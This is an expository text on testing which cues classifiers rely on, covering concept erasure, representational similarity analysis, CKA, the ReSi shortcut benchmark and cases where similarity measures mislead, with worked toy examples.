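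### Erasing too much or too little

The controls don't solve the problem of correlated features. Suppose most large figures are stars, so a size decoder gives a weight of 0.6 to shape and 0.8 to size. Erasing the decoder's direction changes the shape unit's value from s to 0.64s − 0.48z, where z is the size unit's value. A network that computed its "star" score as 2s, ignoring size, now computes 1.28s − 0.96z. For a large star (s = z = 1), the score falls from 2 to 0.32, and the probability of "star" falls from 88% to 58%. A researcher could easily mistake this drop for evidence that the network relied on size, when the erasure created that dependence.

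Kumar and colleagues found this failure when they applied INLP to text classifiers that did not use the concept being erased. The classifiers either began to use it or became less accurate at their main task. As the correlation between concept and label grew, erasure removed more of the features needed for the task, until the classifier was only guessing. Supplying the erased concept's labels again is a poor safeguard in such cases, because a concept label that correlates with the answer can restore accuracy whether or not the original network used the concept.

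The same thing happens with images. In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023) erased the background from the last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds, then trained a new linear classifier on what remained. With INLP and two newer methods, RLACE and LEACE, accuracy fell when bird and background were strongly correlated. These classifiers did much worse on common combinations, such as landbirds on land, than on rare ones. In the toy calculation, likewise, a small star's score rises from 2 to 2.24 while a large star's falls.

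Erasing directions from raw pixels makes the problem visible. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022), which introduced RLACE, shows that removing one direction from small greyscale face photographs stops a linear classifier from detecting glasses or a smile. When Holstege and colleagues made smiles and glasses correlate, existing erasure methods changed the pixels of both.

To fix this, they estimate a direction for the cue and a direction for the task together, and require the two to be at right angles. They erase a direction only if it predicts the cue better than it predicts the task label. This preserved more of the task features in the image experiments, but a network may store the cue and the task features in overlapping directions. Because they trained a new classifier after erasure, their accuracy figures measure how well the method repairs a network, not how much the original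 network relied on the background.

Erasure can also remove too little. INLP and LEACE prevent linear decoding, but a later nonlinear layer may still extract the cue. In artificial data where Holstege and colleagues knew the true features, LEACE stopped linear classifiers from predicting the cue's label but left information about the underlying feature. If a network can still use the cue after erasure, its output may stay the same, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that it ignores the cue.

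*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) recommends replacing INLP with methods that remove the target information more precisely, which helps with some of this. Another option is to replace a value instead of deleting it, as Emneby and colleagues did with birth years. In the toy task, this means giving a large star the size value of a small one, so the activations along that direction stay within their normal range. But if the direction mixes size with shape, the replacement will still change both.

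When a cue is easy to edit, researchers can check the erasure with edited images. If erasing size has worked, the network should give the same output for a small and a large version of the same star. To test whether the erasure removes too much, researchers can apply it to a network that never learned to use the cue. Holstege and colleagues did this with a text classifier whose training sentences all lacked the spurious punctuation. Their own method left its accuracy unchanged, while the other methods lowered it more as the correlation in the data used for erasure increased.

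## Representational similarity analysis as a test for cues

A decoder can show that a layer carries information about an object's size, but not how much of the layer's activity depends on it. In a network without noise, a decoder can separate small objects from large ones even when their activations are very close together. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures how far apart a network's responses to different images are, and compares these distances with those that each candidate cue would produce.

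Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, proposed RSA as a way to relate brain recordings, behaviour and computational models to one another. Relating models to brain recordings is difficult because nobody knows which unit of a model corresponds to which neuron or voxel (the small block of tissue that a brain scanner measures). The same problem arises between two artificial networks. Two copies of ResNet-18 that start from different random weights have the same number of units, but the twelfth unit in one need not respond to the same thing as the twelfth unit in the other. RSA doesn't require matching units, because the distance between the responses to two images can be computed within any system that responds to both.

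### From images to a table of distances

The researcher chooses a set of images, runs each one through the frozen network and records the vector of activations at one layer. The researcher then computes the distance between the vectors for every pair of images. These distances form the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), which has one row and one column per image. The matrix is symmetric with zeros on the diagonal, so n images give one distance for each of n(n − 1)/2 distinct pairs, which is 28 distances for eight images and 4,186 for 92.

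*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes an RDM for 92 images in the human inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system. The images formed two large clusters, animate and inanimate, with a smaller cluster of human and animal faces within the animate one. Such a table can suggest what a system distinguishes before anyone has a hypothesis, but testing for a particular cue also requires a prediction.

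The prediction is a model RDM, which contains the distances expected if only the cue mattered. For a cue with two values, the simplest model RDM has a 0 for each pair of images that share a value and a 1 for every other pair. For horizontal position, each entry could be the horizontal distance in pixels between the two objects. Nili and colleagues also use "model RDM" for RDMs from computational models and from human behaviour, such as ratings of how different two objects look or how often people confuse them.

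The simplest comparison takes the distances from one half of each table, writes them as two columns and correlates them, separately for each cue. The alternative is a regression that predicts the network's distances from all the model RDMs together:

distance = constant + b₁ × shape + b₂ × size + b₃ × position

Here "shape" is 1 if the two images differ in shape and 0 if they don't, and the other cues are coded the same way. The two comparisons can give quite different results, even for a tiny network without noise.

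### Eight images and three cues

Take the balanced set of stars and moons, with one image for each combination of shape, size and position, and code each cue as +1 or −1. Suppose a layer has three units with the activations

(1 × shape, 2 × size, 0.5 × position)

Two figures that differ only in shape have first activations of +1 and −1, so the squared distance between them is 4. A difference in size changes the second activation by 4, which adds 16 to the squared distance, and a difference in position adds 1. The 28 pairs fall into seven kinds.

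| The two figures differ in | Number of pairs | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 4 | 1 |
| Shape | 4 | 4 |
| Shape and position | 4 | 5 |
| Size | 4 | 16 |
| Size and position | 4 | 17 |
| Shape and size | 4 | 20 |
| All three | 4 | 21 |

The network's RDM is thus 4 times the shape model, plus 16 times the size model, plus the position model. Across the 28 pairs, its correlation is 0.97 with the size model, 0.07 with the shape model and −0.15 with the position model.

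The negative correlation comes from the set of images, even though a difference in position always makes two images more distant. No image is paired with itself, so two images in the same position must differ in shape, size or both. Their average squared distance is 13.3, compared with 11 for pairs in different positions. For the same reason, any two of the three model RDMs have a correlation of −0.17. The near-zero correlation for shape is also misleading, since a difference in shape always adds 4 to the squared distance.

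Regression on all three model RDMs avoids this and recovers the weights 4, 16 and 1 exactly, but only if the list of cues is complete. Without the size model, it gives weights of 0.8 for shape and −2.2 for position.

Regression also can't separate cues that always vary together. Suppose a researcher shows the same network only large stars and small moons, in both positions. The correlation with the shape model rises from 0.07 to above 0.99, although the network hasn't changed. The correlation with the size model is the same, because the two model RDMs are identical for these four images. Images for RSA, like those for training a decoder, should therefore break up the correlations between cues in the training data.

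RSA can miss a cue even when the list is complete and the images are balanced. Suppose a layer has eight units, one for each combination of shape, size and position, and each image activates only its own unit. Every pair of images then has a squared distance of 2, so the regression gives a constant of 2 and a weight of zero for every cue. A linear decoder could still recover all three cues perfectly. Model RDMs for single cues fit best when the network codes the cues along separate directions, as in the three-unit layer.

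### Choosing a distance and a correlation

The regression recovered the weights 4, 16 and 1 exactly because squared Euclidean distances add up when cues lie along perpendicular directions. Unsquared distances don't add up this way, so the same regression on them gives 0.74 for shape, 2.68 for size and 0.07 for position. The order is still right, but shape now has about 11 times the weight of position instead of 4 times.

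Many studies use the correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between two activation vectors. It ignores the average activation and the overall strength of the response. This helps when a researcher wants to disregard response strength, but it can hide the effect of a nuisance variable. If enlarging a star simply doubled the activation of every unit, the correlation distance between the small and the large star would be zero, even though the Euclidean distance would not be.

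A third option, the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for correlated noise between measurement channels. It is useful mainly for brain recordings, since a frozen network normally gives the same activations each time it processes an image.

The result also depends on which type of correlation is used to compare the two tables. The correlations above are Pearson correlations, which measure how well a straight line relates the two sets of distances. Nili and colleagues recommend rank correlations, because they use only the order of the distances, unless there is good reason to expect a straight line. In the eight-image example, Spearman's rank correlation is 0.87 for size, 0.29 for shape and 0 for position. The value for shape is four times the Pearson correlation, with the same activations and model RDM.

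A model RDM made of zeros and ones leaves most pairs tied, and Spearman's correlation tends to give such coarse predictions high scores. Nili and colleagues recommend Kendall's τ_A instead. It compares every two entries and equals the number of comparisons in which both RDMs give the same order, minus the number in which they give opposite orders, divided by the total number of comparisons. Ties count only toward the total. With τ_A, the size model scores 0.51 in the example, and a model with all the correct distances scores 0.89. With Spearman's correlation, they score 0.87 and 1.00, a much narrower gap.

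Even without noise, the 28 distances are not independent, because each image appears in seven of them, so an ordinary significance test would overstate the evidence. One remedy in the toolbox is to shuffle the image labels of one table many times and count how often the shuffled labels give a correlation at least as high.

### Centered kernel alignment

Much of the work on artificial networks uses centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019. It starts from similarities instead of distances. In the common linear version, one subtracts each unit's average over all images and then takes the dot product of the activation vectors for every two images. If K and L are the resulting tables for two networks, then

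CKA = Σ K(i, j) L(i, j) / √(Σ K(i, j)² × Σ L(i, j)²)

where each sum runs over all entries, including the diagonal. The result lies between 0 and 1.

Linear CKA and RSA with squared Euclidean distances start from the same information. Subtracting the row and column averages from a table of squared distances, then adding back the overall average, gives −2 times the table K. RSA correlates the original distances, leaving out the diagonal, while CKA compares the centred tables.

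In the example, if L comes from a system that responds to a single cue, CKA is 0.97 for size, 0.24 for shape and 0.06 for position. The negative value disappears because centring removes the overlap between the tables for the three cues when the set of images is balanced. The three values are in the ratio 4 : 1 : 0.25, the same ratio as the variances of the three units. CKA is thus just as sensitive as RSA to how strongly a layer codes a cue, and this variance bias also affects comparisons between networks.

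### A decision that ignores the largest cue

An output added to the three-unit layer could use only the first activation, answering "star" if it is positive and "moon" if it is negative. The network's reliance on size would then be zero, but size would still have four times the weight of shape in the RDM and a correlation of 0.97.

Another output could use only the second activation and classify every figure by its size. The two networks would disagree on half of the eight images but have identical RDMs at the hidden layer. No other distance, correlation or regression computed from that layer's activations could distinguish the networks, because they differ only after that layer.

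In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) imagine a similar case, in which a brain area's activity is related to an apple's ripeness only because of spillover from its neighbour. The area has no role in judging ripeness, but its RDM might fit a ripeness model very well.

One can also compute the RDM from the network's output. For the output that depends only on shape, the squared distance is 4 between a star and a moon and 0 between any two stars or any two moons, so the correlation with the shape model is now 1. The four pairs that differ only in size have a distance of 0, which is direct evidence that the network doesn't rely on size for these images. But that evidence comes from changing one cue and observing the output, as in a controlled sweep, and doesn't require the other 24 pairs.

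### Comparing a network with reference networks

A model RDM of zeros and ones is a crude prediction of a real network's RDM. A network that classifies birds by their background still responds to colours, edges and the birds themselves, and its RDM will reflect all of them. For a more realistic prediction, a researcher can replace the model RDM with the RDM of a reference network, which has been trained to rely on a known cue.

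To test for reliance on backgrounds, for example, a researcher could train one group of networks on images where only the background predicts the label, and another group on images where only the bird does. Each group needs several networks with different random starting weights, because networks trained the same way still produce different RDMs. The researcher could confirm which cue each network relies on by swapping backgrounds and birds in test images. The researcher would then show the same images to these networks and the network under investigation, and compare their RDMs.

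A new network's similarity to a group is judged against the similarity among the group's members. If the background networks have an average RSA correlation of 0.6 with one another, a new network that correlates 0.55 with them is about as similar to them as they are to each other. The same 0.55 would be much weaker evidence that the new network relies on the background if the background networks correlated 0.95 with one another, or if the new network also correlated 0.55 with the bird networks.

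### The shortcut test in the ReSi benchmark

RSA can test for cues only if networks that rely on different cues have different RDMs. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) tested this in *RESI*, which benchmarks 24 measures of similarity between networks, including RSA and CKA. The ReSi benchmark covers networks for images, text and graphs, and one of its six tests is about shortcuts.

For the image version, the researchers assigned each class a colour and put a small coloured dot at a random place in every picture. They trained one group of networks on images where the dot always had the colour of the correct class, and another on images where the dot's colour was random and so didn't indicate the class. In other groups, the dot indicated the class in 25%, 50% or 75% of the training images. Each group had five networks with different random seeds.

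Klabunde and colleagues checked that the training had worked by measuring every network's accuracy on test images with random dots. Networks that had learned to rely on the dots did worse. The groups at 25% and 50% were not clearly separate from the others, so the researchers kept only those at 0%, 75% and 100%.

They then took activations from the last hidden layer, again for test images with random dots. The dots need to be random for the same reason that the eight-image set needs to be balanced. If every dot matched its class, grouping the images by dot or by object would give the same RDM. With random dots, activations should be similar for images with the same dot colour if the network relies on dots, and for images of the same class if it relies on objects.

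Fifteen networks form 105 pairs, of which 30 are within a group. A good measure should give these 30 higher similarities than the other 75. Klabunde and colleagues ranked the pairs from most to least similar and scored each measure by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of pairs up to that point that are within a group, and recall is the share of the 30 within-group pairs already found. The area is 1 if all 30 come first, and about 0.29 on average if the order is random.

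The table shows the scores for four measures. The researchers computed RSA with correlation distance and Spearman's correlation, and used the linear version of CKA. SVCCA discards directions with little variance from two networks' activations, then finds the directions whose values correlate most strongly between the networks and averages the correlations. The magnitude difference averages each network's activation vectors over all images and compares only the lengths of the two averages. ImageNet-100 consists of 100 ImageNet classes, and CIFAR-100 consists of small photographs in 100 classes.

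| Network | Dataset | RSA | CKA | SVCCA | Magnitude difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet-100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-34 | ImageNet-100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet-100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| VGG11 | ImageNet-100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| VGG19 | ImageNet-100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet-100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
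| ViT-L/32 | ImageNet-100 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| ResNet-101 | CIFAR-100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| VGG11 | CIFAR-100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| VGG19 | CIFAR-100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| ViT-B/32 | CIFAR-100 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| ViT-L/32 | CIFAR-100 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

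RSA and CKA separated the groups perfectly for all five convolutional networks on both datasets. They did less well with the vision transformers, especially the larger one, ViT-L/32. The transformer groups may have been less distinct because all the transformers started from pretrained weights, while the convolutional networks started from random ones. Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because ViT-B/32 was also pretrained and its groups separated perfectly on ImageNet-100.

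Not every measure fails on ViT-L/32. Orthogonal Procrustes, which rotates one network's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference, scored 0.99 for this model on ImageNet-100 and 0.77 on CIFAR-100, the latter close to CKA's score.

The good results also don't carry over to every kind of network. In the text version of the test, the shortcut was a special token at the start of each sentence. For BERT on a set of film reviews, RSA scored only 0.47 and CKA 0.38 when the researchers took activations from the token that feeds the final classifier. Klabunde and colleagues found no measure that was best across all their tests and recommend choosing one to suit the task.

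### What separated groups leave unknown

A perfect score in the shortcut test means that networks with the same training were more similar to one another than to networks with different training, but it doesn't identify what made them similar. Relying on the dots also reduced accuracy on the test images, so the groups differed in accuracy as well as in their response to dots. Klabunde and colleagues had selected the groups for their distinct accuracies. Someone who knew only those accuracies could have sorted most of the networks without looking at any activations.

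The magnitude difference is further evidence of this, because on CIFAR-100 it separated the ResNet-18 groups almost perfectly and the VGG11 groups perfectly, even though it reduces each network to a single number. That number doesn't measure which images a network represents similarly, so it can't show whether the network groups images by dot or by object. RSA and CKA do use that information, but their score of 1.00 doesn't prove that the information separated the groups of networks.

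Differences in training other than the cue can also separate groups of networks. In a test without shortcuts, Klabunde and colleagues added different amounts of random noise to the training images. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100, RSA distinguished the resulting groups with a score of 0.98 and CKA with 0.90. A network's RDM could therefore differ from those of a reference group because of noise in its training images, not a different cue. The safest references have the same architecture as the network under investigation and the same training apart from the cue.

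Every network also has a most similar reference group, even if none of the groups relies on the same cue as the network. A network that relies on the background would be closer to either the dot networks or the object networks, and a researcher who considered only those two groups would put it in the wrong one. Checking whether its similarity to the group falls within the range among the group's own members would catch some of these errors, but it wouldn't catch a network that encodes a cue strongly without using it.

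The three-unit layer shows how that happens. Suppose one reference network relies on size and has the activations from the example, with weights of 1, 2 and 0.5 for shape, size and position. Another relies on shape and has weights of 2, 1 and 0.5. The network whose output uses only shape has an RSA correlation of 1.00 with the size reference and 0.31 with the shape reference, so the comparison wrongly suggests that it relies on size. This error is less likely at the last hidden layer of a trained network, where training usually strengthens the features the output needs, but the easy features in Hermann and Lampinen's experiments are a reason not to rule it out.

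In ReSi, too, similar activations only weakly predicted similar outputs. Klabunde and colleagues trained ten networks that differed only in their random seeds and checked whether the pairs with the least similar activations also had the most different output probabilities. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100, the rank correlation was 0.12 with RSA, which was not significant, and 0.30 with CKA. These networks probably differed little in the cues they relied on, so this test is harder than telling dot networks from object networks. The researchers also acknowledge that two networks can behave identically and still work differently inside.

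The benchmark doesn't test how precisely RSA can measure reliance either. Without the groups at 25% and 50%, the remaining groups were far apart, and the score depends only on whether pairs of networks are in the right order. A similarity halfway between two reference groups needn't mean that a network relies on the shortcut half as much.

A researcher can recolour a coloured dot and record the change in output, so this indirect evidence isn't needed for that cue. Reference networks are more useful for cues that are hard to edit, such as a patient's sex in a brain scan. A researcher can train some networks on scans where sex predicts the diagnosis and others on scans where it doesn't, without having to produce scans that differ only in sex. Measuring each network's accuracy on men and women with and without the disease would then show whether the two groups of networks differ in how much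 they rely on sex.

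## When representational similarity gives the wrong answer

Comparing a classifier with reference networks by their representational dissimilarity matrices (RDMs) can be misleading, because two networks that rely on different cues can have nearly identical RDMs, and two that compute the same answers can have very different ones.

### Different cues with the same distances

An RDM doesn't show which image property produces its distances. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) describes two systems, one that responds only to how reflective an object's surface is and one that responds only to its shape. A glossy balloon and a light bulb are similar in both respects, and a dog differs from a light bulb in both. The two systems will therefore have similar RDMs for these objects.

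Reflectance and shape are a second-order confound in such images, because pairs of images that differ more in reflectance also tend to differ more in shape. An ordinary confound only has to predict the label.

Whether two cues are confounded in this way depends on the images. For example, four images show a cat, a dog, a ship and a plane, each with a white dot. One layer responds only to the objects, and another only to the dot's pixel column, so in that second layer the distance between two images is the number of columns between their dots. In the first set of images, the dot is in column 2 for the dog, 4 for the cat, 24 for the ship and 28 for the plane. The second set swaps two of these positions, putting the dog's dot in column 24 and the ship's in column 2.

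| Pair | Object layer | Dot layer, first set | Dot layer, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Ship and plane | 3 | 4 | 26 |
| Cat and ship | 8 | 20 | 2 |
| Dog and ship | 9 | 22 | 22 |
| Cat and plane | 10 | 24 | 24 |
| Dog and plane | 11 | 26 | 4 |

The Pearson correlation between the two layers' distances is above 0.99 for the first set and −0.44 for the second. Dujmović and colleagues use "mimic effect" for a high similarity between systems that respond to different properties. They use "modulation effect" for a similarity that changes when only the test images change.

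The paper's simplest example uses points on a plane. In one system, similarity depends on the straight-line distance between two points, and in the other it depends on the angle between them at the origin. Clusters centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1) are 9.9 units and 76 degrees apart, so both systems separate them and the two systems' similarity tables correlate strongly. Clusters centred on (1, 1) and (8, 8) are also 9.9 units apart but lie in the same direction from the origin, so only the distance-based system separates them and the correlation is low.

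### One informative pixel

Dujmović and colleagues then produced both effects in trained image classifiers. They trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and measured the typical distance between each pair of classes in its last convolutional layer. In a copy of the dataset, they added one pixel to every image at a location that depended only on the image's class. They used a search procedure to choose ten locations whose pairwise distances had a rank correlation above 0.90 with the network's class distances. For comparison, they made other versions in which the two sets of distances were uncorrelated or negatively correlated.

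The networks trained on these versions classified test images perfectly when the pixel was present and at about chance when it was missing. The normally trained network was equally accurate with and without the pixel. These results make clear which cue each network relied on.

When the test images contained the pixel and its locations mirrored the normal network's class distances, the RSA score between the pixel network and the normal network was almost at the ceiling, comparable to the score between two normally trained networks. The scores were much lower when the locations didn't mirror those distances, and all of the pixel networks scored low on images without the pixel.

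Dujmović and colleagues argue that if the pixel network had learned the same features as the normal one and merely didn't use them in its final classifier, the score would have been high wherever the pixels were placed. Features left over from ImageNet pretraining can't explain the difference between placements, because all of these networks started from the same pretraining.

The choice of test images probably helped the scores reach the ceiling. The researchers used the five images per class whose activations were closest to the class average. Fifty images form 1,225 pairs, of which only 100 are within a class. The score therefore depended mostly on distances between classes, and the researchers had designed the pixel locations to match those distances. More varied images might have given a lower score.

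In a two-class task, a cue that matches the label in every test image does not have to be specially designed to match the distances between classes, because there is only one such distance.

### Comparisons with monkey and human brains

The same method works when the other system is a brain. Dujmović and colleagues used recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques shown 3,200 images in eight categories. They added a white patch of 5 × 5 pixels to each image, choosing its locations to mirror the distances between categories in the monkeys' responses. This time they trained the patch networks from random weights, so that no features from ImageNet could contribute.

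These networks relied entirely on the patch, but their RSA score with the monkeys' cortex matched that of a network trained on ImageNet and then on the unaltered images. The scores were again significantly lower when the patches were in other locations. Eight categories give only 28 distances, which makes a match easier to arrange, but the results were similar when the researchers compared all 3,200 images.

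The researchers' last study did not use the target RDM to place the confound, which avoids the objection that the earlier patches were contrived. They took the 92 images from the human brain study described earlier and placed a pixel in each according to the category hierarchy. In one arrangement, pixels for inanimate objects were near the top and those for animate ones near the bottom, with humans on the left and animals on the right. Pixels for faces were closer to each other than to those for bodies. Averaged over five such arrangements, networks trained with these pixels matched human cortex as well as a normally trained network did. Networks trained with randomly placed pixels matched it significantly less well.

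A cue therefore only needs distances that follow the hierarchy of categories, not ones that copy a brain's RDM in detail. Colour or texture might well meet this condition, since cats and dogs resemble each other in both more than either resembles a ship. Dujmović and colleagues conclude that the error is "not just possible but also probable". This goes beyond their evidence, because they still placed the cue themselves and didn't measure how closely colour or texture follows the hierarchy in real photographs. They acknowledge that their results can't show whether such confounds caused the similarities in earlier studies. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, a 2024 version of the work, argues that the confounds probably exist in datasets researchers use, but supports this with the same kind of simulation.

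Some philosophers and neuroscientists would deny that the match is an error, because they hold that a representation is only a pattern of similarities. By that definition, two systems with the same RDM have the same representation. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the match can disappear with another set of images, and that this view leaves out whether a system responds to shape or to reflectance. The second reply is decisive for someone who wants to know which cue a classifier relies on.

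### A cue that the network uses but the RDM barely shows

RSA can also miss a cue that a network needs for half of its answers. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small fully connected networks to give two answers about strings of 32 binary inputs. The easy answer was the value of one input, and the hard answer was whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1. The two features were statistically independent, and the trained networks gave both answers perfectly on new data.

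The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each feature accounted for. They used linear regression to predict the activations from the feature's value alone and calculated

share of variance = 1 − Σ|h − ĥ|² / Σ|h − h̄|²

where h is the vector of activations for an input, ĥ is the predicted vector and h̄ is the average over all inputs. In a later discussion of the same experiment, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, put the easy feature's share at over 50% and the hard feature's at around 5%.

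When an easy feature has ten times the variance of a hard one, RSA barely detects the hard one. Suppose a layer encodes only these two features, along perpendicular directions. Over a large balanced set of inputs, its squared distances would correlate at 0.995 with a model RDM for the easy feature and at only 0.10 with one for the hard feature.

The hard feature mattered to the output despite its small share. In 2024, Lampinen and colleagues changed a network's activations by adding multiples of the difference between the activations predicted for a feature's two values. This could reverse all of the network's outputs for that feature without affecting those for the other feature, unless the change was extremely large. Reversing the hard feature's outputs took a smaller change than reversing the easy feature's, so the output evidently responds strongly to a small signal.

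Comparisons between networks have the same bias. Hermann and Lampinen reported in 2020 that networks trained on both an easy and a hard feature had RDMs most similar to those of networks trained on the easy one alone. They also found that easy features gave more consistent representations across training runs. In the later experiments, two networks that both computed odd-or-even features could be less similar to each other than either was to a network that computed only easy features.

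This undermines comparisons with reference networks. If networks that rely on a hard cue hardly resemble one another, another network's low similarity to them is no evidence that it does not rely on that cue. A network that relies on an easier cue can even resemble them more closely than they resemble one another.

A network that uses both an easy and a hard feature does share a computation with one that uses only the easy feature, so Lampinen and colleagues (2025) do not call the measured similarity false. The mistake is to conclude that the first network computes nothing else. In a medical classifier, an easy shortcut could dominate the RDM even though the network also relies heavily on signs of disease. A shortcut that is hard to extract could go unnoticed even if it is just as important to the output.

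### Why some features take up less variance

The order of learning is part of the explanation. Networks learn the easy feature almost immediately, so it shapes the hidden layer first. Its variance keeps growing long after the network has learned it, particularly while the network is learning the hard feature. Training a network on the hard feature first and then adding the easy one narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still dominated.

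The other cause is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways that lead to different distances. The simplest example is exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Consider two networks with two hidden units each:

- In network A, one unit is on if at least one input is 1, and the other is on if both are. The output is the first unit minus the second.
- In network B, one unit is on if only the first input is 1, and the other is on if only the second input is 1. The output is their sum.

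Both outputs are correct for all four possible inputs. The table gives the squared distances between the hidden activations.

| Pair of inputs | Network A | Network B | Do the XOR answers differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 and 01 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 00 and 10 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 00 and 11 | 2 | 0 | No |
| 01 and 10 | 0 | 2 | No |
| 01 and 11 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 10 and 11 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

The two RDMs have a correlation of −1, although the networks compute the same function. Each RDM has a correlation of 0 with a model RDM for the XOR answer. No transformation can turn one network's activations into the other's, because A gives the same activations for 01 and 10, and B gives the same activations for 00 and 11. An easy feature that copies an input doesn't have this problem, because all the simple ways of coding it are linearly equivalent.

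A larger network can mix several ways of computing the hard feature, which spreads the variance due to that feature over many directions. To account for this, Lampinen and colleagues predicted the activations from every possible pattern of the inputs relevant to the hard feature. Four inputs give 16 patterns, and any way of computing the feature from those inputs is a linear function of the pattern labels. This adjustment alone left a large gap between the easy and hard features' shares of the variance. When the researchers also trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap vanished, and in some cases the hard feature had a slightly larger share, so both the mixing of solutions and the training order contribute to the gap.

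A feature's frequency also affects how much variance it takes up. Features present in 10% of the training data took up less than equally difficult ones present in 50%, even though the networks learned all of them perfectly.

The cue that is easiest to learn is not always the most prominent in a network's representations. In 2024, Lampinen and colleagues trained convolutional networks to name the colour, texture and shape of objects in artificial images. In plain convolutional networks, colour was the easiest to learn and, as expected, accounted for the most variance. In ResNets, which add each block's input to its output, shape accounted for the most variance, although it was the slowest to learn. When the images contained three objects, colour and texture accounted for more variance than shape in both kinds of network. The size and direction of the bias depend on the architecture and the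 task, so no fixed correction can remove it.

### When the same function gives the same distances

If many different RDMs are compatible with one function, it is worth asking what would make the RDM informative. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, answer this exactly for networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity. Such a network computes

output = W₂ × W₁ × x

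where x is the input, W₁ × x is the hidden layer and W₂ contains the output weights. One can multiply W₁ by any invertible matrix Q and compensate by multiplying W₂ by its inverse. The output stays the same, but the distances in the hidden layer usually change, unless Q only rotates or reflects the activations.

For example, suppose a hidden layer encodes shape s and size z separately, and the output is 3s + 2z. If the size activation is multiplied by 10 and its output weight is reduced from 2 to 0.2, the output does not change. But the squared distance between the hidden activations for a small star and a large star rises from 4 to 400, while the squared distance between those for a star and a moon of the same size stays at 4.

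Braun and colleagues prove that the training data determine the similarity table uniquely if the network minimises either the sum of its squared weights or the combined size of its hidden activations and output weights. In the example, with balanced images, either condition forces the hidden layer to carry only the combination 3s + 2z. Changing the shape then moves the activations 1.5 times as far as changing the size does, and it changes the score 1.5 times as much. Under either condition, a network with the output 2s would not carry size. RSA would be a good guide to reliance in networks that meet either condition because their hidden layers would not carry cues that the output doesn't use.

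Most solutions are less constrained. Randomly changing the weights of some networks without changing their outputs made the RSA correlation between the networks fluctuate unpredictably. The correlation stayed constant for networks that met the conditions. But the two conditions usually lead to different tables, so two constrained networks that compute the same function can still have an imperfect RSA score.

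Neither accuracy on new data nor robustness to input noise indicates that a network is constrained in this way. Only robustness to weight noise favours the constrained solutions. These proofs cover linear networks, but Braun and colleagues also tested a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units on handwritten digits. They altered its hidden activations so that a plot of them showed two elephants, and the network still assigned every training image to the same class as before.

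The elephant examples prove that a network can classify accurately with almost any geometry, but they don't show that ordinary training would produce such a strange one. When the same network was trained normally from small initial weights, its similarity table reflected the digit classes. How close other trained classifiers come to the constrained solutions is an open question.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) are more optimistic in *Contravariance Theory*. They argue that a hard task leaves few possible solutions, so networks that solve it without redundant units must resemble each other. They measure a task's difficulty at a layer by m, the smallest number of nonlinear units the layer needs to reach a given loss. If a linear map plus a constant converts one network's activations exactly into the other's at two adjacent layers, then at least m units in the first network's earlier layer match individual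 units in the other network, apart from scaling. For example, if the layer has 1,000 units and the task requires 800, at least 80% of the layer's units match.

By a further theorem, if two networks have no redundant units and their last-layer activations agree up to such a map, their earlier layers agree as well, except for rare combinations of weights. Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that nobody has shown whether real networks lack redundant units or whether training avoids those combinations.

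Their argument also doesn't justify using ordinary RSA. If a layer contains ten copies of its size unit, a difference in size contributes ten times as much to the squared distance, but the next layer can compensate by dividing its weights on those copies by ten. Two networks whose units match can therefore have arbitrarily different RDMs. Yamins and Nayebi show that one can remove such redundancy before comparing networks, and that linear CKA needs a similar correction.

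Shortcuts weaken the guarantee further. If a white pixel reveals the class, m is small even when the objects are hard to recognise, because a network needs few nonlinear units to find the pixel. The theorem then guarantees only a little similarity between two networks that classify the images correctly.

### Varying the cues independently

Dujmović and colleagues recommend comparing systems on more varied images and running controlled experiments that manipulate the cues in question. This works well against the mimic effect. If we combine each of the four objects in the earlier example with each of the four dot columns, we get 16 images and 120 distances. The correlation between the object layer and the dot layer is then −0.10, which differs from zero only because no image is paired with itself. The ReSi benchmark uses the same precaution, with randomly coloured dots on its test images.

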